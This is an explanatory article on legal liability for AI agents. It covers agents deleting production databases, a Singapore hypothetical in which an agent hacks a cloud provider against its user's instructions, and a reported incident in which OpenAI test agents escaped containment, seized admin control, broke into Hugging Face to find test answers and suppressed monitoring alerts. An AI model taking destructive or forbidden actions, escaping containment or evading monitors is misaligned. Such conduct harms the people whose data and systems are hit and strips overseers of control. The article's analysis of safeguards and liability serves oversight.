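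**Separating test and live systems.** PocketOS had separate environments, but one token gave access to both. Each environment needs its own credentials, and preferably its own account, so that a mistake in one cannot affect the other. Maintaining two systems takes work, and moving each change from test to live takes time. Confusing the two is a recurring problem. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database.

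The best-known earlier case is from July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The agent said the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test and live databases automatically. It could fix the problem alone because it supplied both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, the agent and the database came from different companies, and each could point to something the other should have done.

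**Human approval.** If Cursor or Railway had shown Crane the request and asked whether to delete the live volume, he would presumably have refused. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or typing in the volume's name. Confirming a deletion this way takes a few seconds, but if every request needed approval, a programmer with 200 requests a day would spend more than half an hour on them at ten seconds each.

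In practice people don't spend that long. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but people get used to clicking "yes" when it is nearly always right. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

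Watching an agent works when it goes wrong slowly. It would not have helped during a nine-second deletion, or in the case described in *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), where Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

A second AI model could instead review the requests and block the dangerous ones. It may well do better than a tired programmer, but when Anthropic tested such a reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17% of them. To make better use of human attention, agents should probably ask rarely, and only about acts that nobody can undo.

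**Delayed deletion** reduces the number of such acts. With a 48-hour delay on every route, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the rental firms might have noticed only a short interruption. The delay doesn't slow the agent, and the company pays only for the extra storage. A delay doesn't help if an agent publishes private records or sends money to a stranger, since other people have the records or the money within seconds.

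**Separate backups** limit the damage when other safeguards fail. A nightly copy held by another company, under credentials the agent could not reach, would have reduced PocketOS's loss from three months of data to one day at most. Copying adds little delay to the agent's work, but someone has to test periodically that the copies can be restored. In the case Antipov reported, backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse loss, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

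Logs make it possible to establish what happened without relying on the agent's apology, though they would not have saved the database. A useful log records each command, the credential the agent used, the instruction it was working on and any approval a person gave. The log must be stored where the agent cannot alter it, and it should leave out passwords. Recording this barely slows an agent. For PocketOS, the evidence would have been split between Cursor's record of the commands and Railway's record of the request. A company in that position may have to ask the suppliers it is considering suing for evidence.

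## Singapore's test case: a negligence claim over an agent that ignored instructions

The rental firms that lost their bookings at least had a contract with PocketOS. A stranger harmed by somebody else's agent usually has no contract with anyone involved and has to rely on negligence. An article in Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly addressing such a claim, so the Singapore lawyers in IMDA's working group wrote a hypothetical case. Their discussion paper of May 2026 identifies where the claim could fail but gives no verdict.

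### The midnight class

Company Y offers a computer-use agent as a personal assistant for daily activities such as restaurant bookings. The agent operates a computer by interpreting screenshots and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and make users responsible for whatever it does.

A user called Alice gives the agent a link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details. A cloud provider, Z, stores the document. With every new task, Alice tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as buying something or opening private data she hasn't already authorised. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

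At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, which its service agreement allows. The agent can't open the document, so it hacks into Z's servers despite their industry-standard security. The hack prolongs the downtime, costs Z money and accidentally makes other people's documents public. Some of those people lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact action that would normally require consulting Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

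Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation. They could sue Alice, Y, the model's developer or the company that supplied the browser-control tool. The group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but continued to treat her as a user.

### Duty of care

The claimants must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Singapore's test comes from *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). Harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough (proximity), and there must be no policy reason against a duty. The same test applies to purely financial loss, which helps the claimants, who lost only money.

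The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the defendants could foreseeably harm Z and the others. Proximity was the weak point in the claim, because Y had no dealings with the people whose documents leaked. If Y owed them a duty just because its agent could reach their data, it would owe one to almost everyone with data online, and courts are reluctant to impose a duty that broad.

One argument for proximity is that companies release agents for large-scale use, and customers expect those companies to keep fixing security flaws. Some members also argued that the companies with the most control over an agent are closest to its potential victims. Control is a good reason to choose Y over the other defendants, but it doesn't limit how many people Y would owe a duty to.

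Y's disclaimer could also narrow the duty or prevent it from arising, which would be hard on people who never saw Y's terms. But most of the evidence at this stage is public, so a claimant can read Y's terms, advertising and release notes without Y's cooperation.

### Breach

Next, the claimants have to show that a defendant took less care than a reasonable company or person in its position would. The group started from what each party controlled. The table combines the group's suggestions with the evidence each party would probably have.

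| Party | What reasonable care might include | Evidence it would have | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation | Training records, safety tests | It can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider | Blocking websites it knows to be harmful | Records of clicks and pages | The tool worked correctly |
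| Company Y | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts; approval features; disclosing remaining risks | Test results, built-in instructions, logs | It tested the agent and warned users |
| Alice | Telling the agent when to ask; perhaps watching it | Her instructions | She gave the instruction every time |
| Z | Standard security; perhaps measures aimed at agents | Server logs, security audits | It met the industry standard |

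The claim against Alice looks weakest. The group proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a user can hardly be expected to stay up all night watching an assistant meant to save her work. Z is a claimant, but if its own security was poor, a court could reduce its damages for contributory negligence, and the people whose data leaked could sue it. The group was unsure whether a company that never invited agents onto its systems has to guard against them, for example with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

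Y seems the best target, though the group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards is reasonable. A company that designs an agent to be more autonomous deliberately leaves more detailed decisions to the software. Like the rules PocketOS's agent broke, Alice's instruction was only text, and nothing in the software enforced it. Y could have required her to press a button before certain actions. But hacking through a browser is mostly ordinary clicks and typing, so the software might not detect which actions needed approval. A simpler rule would have been for the agent to stop and notify the user whenever a linked document was unavailable. That would probably have prevented the attack, but it would also have meant missing out on a place in the class.

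Y's warning about unexpected actions is weak evidence of care. Alice couldn't tell from it when the agent was likely to disobey, and it didn't reach the people whose documents leaked. The group acknowledged that specific warnings are hard to write for a product with so many uses. A developer could still publish useful figures, such as how often its model asks for confirmation when told to.

### Causation

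The claimants also have to show that they would not have suffered the loss without the defendant's carelessness. The agent's written reasoning is relevant evidence, but like the PocketOS agent's apology, it may not reflect what produced the action. If it is accurate, it helps Alice, because the agent took account of her instruction and set it aside, so clearer wording would probably have made no difference.

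Other evidence is harder to obtain and interpret. An expert can examine the ordinary code in Y's system, if Y can be made to hand it over. To assess the model, the expert would also need to examine the training data and decide whether it had enough examples, enough variety and correct labels. There is no accepted number of examples for proper training. Some members thought this made it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult evidence and can divide blame between several parties. That reply is more convincing for Z, which has server logs and can probably afford experts, than for someone who lost $2,000 to identity theft.

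### Remoteness and proof of loss

A careless defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable at the time. The group thought hacking a cloud provider was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for a personal assistant. Much would depend on how the court described the harm. Financial loss from leaked personal data is foreseeable when an agent is given access to that data. Loss from a cyberattack on a cloud company is much less foreseeable if the agent's job is to book restaurants.

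Specific incidents are better evidence of foreseeability than a general reputation for surprising behaviour. One agent mentioned in the discussion paper diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The Hugging Face break-in came two months after the paper, so a company releasing an agent now would find it harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable than a company that released one in early 2026.

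Finally, the claimants have to prove the amount of their loss. If the maintenance would have taken two hours and the service was down for nine, Z can claim for the extra seven. Someone whose identity was stolen has to show that the thieves used data from this leak and not an earlier one. Z, the banks and the police hold much of the evidence for that.

### When everyone took care

In the group's hardest case, the developer, Y, Alice and Z all took reasonable precautions and the agent still hacked the servers. The group accepted that this could happen with current safeguards, especially in general-purpose agents. Under negligence law, nobody would be liable, and Z and the people whose data leaked would bear their own losses.

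The group suggested judging whether that outcome is acceptable by looking at what the companies disclosed and disclaimed, what insurance was available, whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent, and whether those who benefit from the agent also carry the risk. The last factor favours the people whose data leaked, who get nothing from the agent, while the developer and Y earn money from it and Alice gets her class. The people whose data leaked also had no practical way to protect themselves except by choosing a different cloud company. Z's position is less clear, because a business can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers.

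It is also unclear whether the hardest case is free of fault. Suppose Y's tests show that the agent attacks another system in one of every 10,000 blocked tasks. If a million users each have one blocked task a month, Y should expect about 100 attacks a month. A court could decide that releasing the agent with full browser access was careless, however good Y's other precautions were. If courts often took that view, negligence would come close to strict liability for agents with known faults.

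### The strict-liability version

The group then considered making the developer, the system provider and the deployer share liability. Claimants would not have to prove carelessness and could sue any of the three. The one that paid could recover contributions from the others, based partly on how much control each had. Because this could take a long time, the law could name one company to pay first.

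Suppose the people whose data leaked lose $300,000 in total, and Y has to compensate them before claiming against the developer. If a court finds the developer 40% responsible, Y recovers $120,000. Y and the developer still argue about training data and safeguards, but they have the evidence, and the victims have already been paid. The arrangement works only if the first payer can afford the compensation, and a small company like Y might not be able to.

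One worry was that liability would have no clear limit. Y's agent could expose a million people's documents in a night, far more people than a defective kettle could burn. At $300 per person, the liability would be $300 million, and some companies might decide not to offer agents at all.

The group also worried that the rule would weaken other people's incentives to take care. If Y pays whatever happens, Alice has less reason to write careful instructions. This matters less here because she did write them and the agent ignored them. It would matter more if users could switch off safeguards, though a strict rule could let Y recover money from a user who had done so. Careful and careless companies would also be equally liable to victims, although a court could later make the careless ones pay a larger share. The later discussion of the US bills covers the economic argument that strict liability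 gives even careful companies a reason to prevent accidents.

As a middle ground, the group suggested limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only people within one or two "hops" of the agent. A one-hop limit would presumably protect Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not the people whose documents were on them, who are the least able to protect themselves. Another option was to keep negligence but ease the claimant's burden with legal presumptions like those in new European Union rules on defective products.

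*Rylands v Fletcher*, the case of the burst reservoir, is the oldest model for a strict rule, but it fits Alice's agent badly. It is more useful to legislators looking for a precedent than to Z's lawyers. The rule applies to someone who brings onto their land something non-natural that is likely to cause damage if it escapes. Courts have applied it to hot works such as welding. An agent that gets into a server by clicking doesn't escape from anyone's land. In England, the House of Lords also held in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) that the type of damage must be foreseeable, so the remoteness problem would arise here too.

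Solicitors Journal also describes a comparison between AI systems and animals. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for harm it caused, while the keeper of a domestic animal was liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous. A simple AI tool might resemble a domestic animal, and an agent with broad permissions might resemble a wild one. If courts treated Y's assistant like a domestic animal, Y's test results would become the most important evidence, because they would show what Y knew about the assistant's behaviour.

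### The English answer

Two months after the Singapore paper, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on non-deliberate harm caused by AI. The taskforce consists of lawyers and academics under Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. It concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime. The statement does not bind courts, but they have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

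The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that a system is autonomous if nobody determined or programmed its outputs in advance. Its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result. This definition is much wider than Singapore's idea of an agent, since it covers a program that only marks possible tumours on a scan for a radiologist to check.

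The taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts, though an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The final statement added that liability can also arise from a non-delegable duty, such as the one a hospital owes its patients. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This resembles the Singapore group's idea of a first payer, but the duty covers only a few close relationships, and Y has no such relationship with Z or the people whose data leaked.

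The taskforce considers developers of narrow applications and careless users more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models, who would usually not be liable for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Y falls between the two kinds of developer because it built an application with almost unlimited uses. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass their losses on to the model's developer.

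If the AI causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets this to mean that more autonomous systems carry more liability. The taskforce's position also seems to conflict with the Singapore group's view that a defendant can be liable if it could have foreseen the type of harm, even if not how it came about. But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the passage in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether an independent event breaks the link between carelessness and loss. The Singapore group was discussing remoteness. Z would still have to prove that Y owed it a duty and was careless. According to A&O Shearman, the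 taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops further.

The taskforce is more optimistic than some of the Singapore lawyers about proving causation. Courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts can run experiments. Suppose Y left out a safeguard, and an expert repeats the midnight task 1,000 times with it and 1,000 times without it. The agent hacks Z in 40 of the runs without the safeguard and 10 of the runs with it. The safeguard would have prevented about three-quarters of the attacks, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one.

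If the safeguard reduced the attacks only from 40 to 25, it would have prevented fewer than half of them, and the claim would fail the but-for test, even though leaving the safeguard out would have raised the risk by 60%. The House of Lords relaxed the test in a comparable situation in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and science could not establish which exposure caused their cancer. The court held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied that exception outside personal injury, so Z would need them to extend it. The experiment would require the same version of the model, and the developer may be the only one that kept a copy.

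The two bodies mostly agree about doctrine. Both start from contract and negligence, and a majority of the Singapore group also thought the common law could handle many cases. They differ more about evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that AI's causation problems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, but some of the Singapore lawyers considered them far worse.

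Their jobs also differed, since the taskforce sets out what the law is and doesn't propose reforms, while the Singapore group was exploring options for policymakers. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, emphasised that people and businesses need to understand who is liable if AI causes loss. A clear answer can meet that need even if it leaves the victim without compensation.

An English court could well reach this result in Alice's case. English negligence law usually allows a claim for purely financial loss only if one party assumed responsibility towards the other. Y did nothing obvious to assume responsibility towards Z, let alone towards people with documents on Z's servers, so their claims could fail before a court examined any logs. They could argue that Y had issued updates to reduce the risk of harm, which the taskforce thinks could make a duty more likely. Strict product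 liability wouldn't help either. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that it covers death, injury and damage to private property, and is probably relevant only to AI in physical products. The people whose data leaked might also have a claim under data protection law, but both bodies left that law out of their analysis.

### Two companies' agents

Now suppose Z's service is working and Y's assistant passes the booking to another agent, made by Company W. Alice's details are in a shared folder that also contains the bank details of 40 members of her running club. Y's assistant gives W's agent access to the folder and tells it the booking is urgent. W's agent has trouble opening the file, so it makes the whole folder public. Thieves then use the bank details. Y's assistant never changes sharing settings, and W's agent could not have reached the folder by itself,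 so neither would have caused the loss alone.

Both companies' systems caused the leak under the but-for test, because it would not have happened if either agent had behaved differently. Breach is harder to prove. Y can produce tests in which its assistant shared access only with booking services, and W can produce tests in which its agent changed settings only on folders it had permission to manage. Each company may have relied on the other to check that Alice approved. If a court found both careless, the club members could generally recover the whole loss from either company, and the two would then divide it.

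The but-for test fails when more agents contribute than were needed to cause the harm. Suppose three companies' agents each send Z's server 400 requests a minute, and it crashes above 700. If any one agent were removed, the other two would still send 800 requests a minute and crash the server, so each company can say its agent made no difference. English law addresses this problem through the principle of material contribution to damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by AI, that together pollute a river beyond a threshold. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the rule could not apply to AI. The claimant would still have to show that each company was careless.

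Srinivasan, in a blog post on multi-agent systems, argues that current liability rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer. Product liability rules for components, for example, assume that a manufacturer chose the parts. In the folder case, Y's assistant chose W's agent while the task was running, possibly without Alice or anyone at Y knowing. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy seems to apply to both companies, since it covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, but it doesn't help the club members prove which company was careless.

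Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log every time one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. If the evidence still left it unclear how to divide the blame, the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, here Y, was mainly responsible. The log would at least show that W's agent made the folder public after a message from Y's assistant. A court would still have to decide whether Y was careless in giving W's agent access to the whole folder, or W was careless in letting its agent change the settings without asking Alice.

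## The Hugging Face break-in: suing when no human intended the act

The Singapore lawyers imagined an agent that hacks a stranger's servers to finish its task. Something similar happened to Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, in July 2026. The agents involved ran on models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted them to attack a real company, but two lawsuits in California claim that OpenAI broke the law.

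### The break-in and the warnings before it

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on containment to keep the agents away from outside systems, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. In its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

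The dates matter for both lawsuits because they show what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. They come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it can't complete tries to get outside its test environment and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some disallowed access around this time |
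| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
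| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

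The discovery on 5 July is the strongest evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Two days before the tests resumed, staff knew that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaws it had found and that the agents then exploited one nobody knew about. That reply does more to show that OpenAI took reasonable care than that the harm was unforeseeable, because the type of harm was the same. Agents in other runs had used strangers' leaked credentials on Hugging Face in May, though a claimant would have to show that someone at OpenAI knew or should have known about it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

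Accounts also differ on who discovered the connection. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert came first and OpenAI informed Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the company took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own.

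### Hacking law looks for a guilty mind

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986), applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to copy the test answers, the intention would have been obvious. But the engineers intended the agents to attack practice targets, which is not the same as intending them to access Hugging Face's computers. Prosecutors can't charge the agents themselves, because they are programs.

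A company can commit a federal crime through an employee who acts within their job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but the employee must also have the required state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, says AI agents may therefore do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* asks what happened to that report and whether OpenAI was criminally reckless. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, which is easier to prove than intention. But the federal Act's provision on reckless damage applies only if the person intentionally accessed the computer, so it would not cover a lab that recklessly let its agents out.

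Weil's point is strongest for criminal law. Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, expects the company operating a security-testing tool to be fully liable if something goes wrong, and rarely able to recover the money from the model's supplier because of contract disclaimers. OpenAI both made and operated the agents here, so Hugging Face would not have to choose between suing the maker and suing the operator.

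Hugging Face could sue for negligence without showing that anyone intended the attack. It would still face the rule against recovering pure economic loss, which the California Supreme Court applied strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Businesses near a huge gas leak lost customers when residents moved out, and the court did not let them recover the lost income from the gas company. Hugging Face is closer to the harm than those businesses were because an agent entered its own servers, and it could argue that the damage to its systems counts as property damage. It may also have a contract claim, depending on the terms, because OpenAI was a customer.

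But Hugging Face seems unlikely to sue. The two companies praised each other after the incident, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* values that request at $100 million. A settlement like that may suit both companies better than a trial, but it would leave others who worry about the next break-in without a court ruling.

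### A nonprofit sues in Hugging Face's place

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants court orders and legal fees but no damages.

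LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law. One of its offences covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer system. This fits the case better than the federal wording because "causes to be accessed" could cover OpenAI's staff, who ran the tests that led to the access but did not access Hugging Face themselves. The state law also requires knowledge rather than the intention required by the federal Act, though it remains unclear what OpenAI had to know.

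If OpenAI only had to know that it was running agents capable of hacking, LASST easily wins the point. But that reading would criminalize much ordinary security testing that went wrong. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to know its agents were getting into somebody's computers without permission. OpenAI stopped the tests on the day it realized they were linked to Hugging Face, which suggests that its security staff had not known earlier.

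*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alternatively alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

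Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and had no proper safeguards. The June decision to let the test continue helps LASST because staff already had an alert. The July repairs help OpenAI because a company trying not to find out about the problem probably would not have investigated and fixed the security holes. LASST needs emails or messages showing that someone expected another escape and chose not to check. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

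Suppose one test run in 1,000 ends with an agent breaking into an outside system, and a lab plans 20,000 runs. It should expect about 20 break-ins, and the chance of none is roughly one in 500 million. The lab can be practically certain that some outside system will be broken into without knowing which one or when. US tort law is cautious about treating this as knowledge. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests limiting intent based on such knowledge to cases where the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group. Otherwise much risky but lawful work would count as intentional harm, such as building a long tunnel when the builder is nearly sure that someone will get hurt. An internet company could belong to a small enough group if earlier agents had targeted it, which is why the May activity on Hugging Face may matter.

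LASST also alleges that the agents acted "knowingly". It cites METR's independent report, which describes some agents' written reasoning as recognising that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". This allegation is the most awkward part of the case because courts usually treat software as a tool, which cannot have knowledge. A court that accepted the reasoning as knowledge would also need a rule for attributing that knowledge to OpenAI, as it would with an employee's. The reasoning is better evidence of what OpenAI could have discovered by reading it.

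### What AB 316 removes

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST says OpenAI is responsible because it was both developer and deployer.

Section 1714.46 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't create a new claim. Similarly, if a law forbade dog owners to argue that the dog acted on its own initiative, someone who was bitten would still have to prove whatever the ordinary law on dogs requires. The section also expressly allows other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

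Section 1714.46 will probably matter most in arguments about causation. A company that left an agent unguarded could argue that the agent's own choice to hack broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. The section should prevent that argument. It less clearly prevents the company from arguing that nobody could have foreseen the hack. Both arguments can rest on the same facts, so judges will have to decide when evidence of unpredictability amounts to the forbidden defence.

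"We did not know" is easier to distinguish. LASST has to prove knowledge under section 502, so OpenAI can argue that the evidence is insufficient without needing a special defence. For the same reason, the section would not have solved the Singapore group's hardest case, where everyone took reasonable care. Company Y could not have blamed the agent, but Z still could not have proved that Y was careless.

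OpenAI may also argue that others contributed to the harm, since the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in other companies' software. These facts might reduce OpenAI's share of a damages award, but they matter less for an injunction. They also seem unlikely to excuse a lab that was testing agents for their ability to find such weaknesses.

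The wording raises another problem for LASST, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents never touched LASST's computers. LASST's harm is the time its staff spent responding. A judge might accept that as harm to the plaintiff, or might decide that the legislature had in mind victims like Hugging Face.

### Can LASST sue at all?

Section 502 lets owners and lessees of computers or data sue if they suffer loss, but LASST owns nothing that the agents entered. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice to sue under this law.

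LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the incident to regulators, civil society groups and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that staff time an organisation diverts to counter a practice that threatens its mission can count as lost money. The doctors' association in that case had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. LASST is an organisation of lawyers who campaign on technology, so OpenAI can argue that briefing people about the incident was LASST's normal work or a step towards suing. Whether the case continues could depend on LASST's timesheets.

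To show causation, LASST must connect OpenAI's conduct to the break-in, and the break-in to its lost time. The first connection seems fairly easy to prove, since the agents could not have attacked anyone if OpenAI had not run them. LASST chose to respond, but the *Aetna* case allows for that if the response was reasonably connected to a real threat to its mission.

If LASST loses on section 502, it can still argue that OpenAI's practices were unfair. It says OpenAI left everyone else to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and it points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. LASST wouldn't have to prove that anyone knew about the intrusion, but the outcome is hard to predict because California courts have used several tests for unfairness.

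Part of the proposed injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July intrusion, it could repeat the same accident without violating that order. An order to keep tests off the internet, or to stop them after a specified kind of alert, would be more useful because a court could check whether OpenAI had complied. LASST's broader request, against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, gives the court more room to impose such an order, but it also includes the word "knowingly".

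### The Attorney General's broader case

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) and OpenAI Group PBC (the company) on 16 November. Bonta also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but he avoids LASST's standing problem because the law authorises the Attorney General to sue for the public without showing any lost money.

Much of the complaint also does not require proof that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Under this law, a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker did not mean to deceive anyone. The state can therefore compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the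 example of continuous monitoring, which OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. A specific promise like that is easier to test than a general statement about caring for safety, which a court may dismiss as ordinary advertising.

The complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap looks bad, but the number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since an agent that reaches a public webpage during a test and one that copies private data may each count once. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents, including in response to subpoenas. The complaint also mentions other targets, including foreign government databases with health information,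 such as the Australian portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June.

Bonta's other legal basis is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares. Traditional examples are a blocked road or a factory that pollutes the air, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger. California courts have also applied public nuisance to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, even though they did not control the houses. But the court relied on evidence that the companies knew at the time that the paint was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because doing so could make manufacturers responsible for almost any social problem connected with their products.

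OpenAI resembles a factory more than a paint company in one respect, because it controls the tests and can stop or change them. The shared right is harder to identify, since Hugging Face suffered a private injury and a risk of future intrusions is less concrete than smoke over a town. The state answers that anything connected to the internet could be next. That claim would be too broad after one isolated accident, but repeated incidents make it stronger. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also cites OpenAI's later discovery that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

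### What would OpenAI have to pay?

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The law doesn't define a violation in a way that fits a group of agents, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as one. The table uses figures reported from the complaint.

| If a violation is | Number | One defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
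| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action the attacking agents took | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

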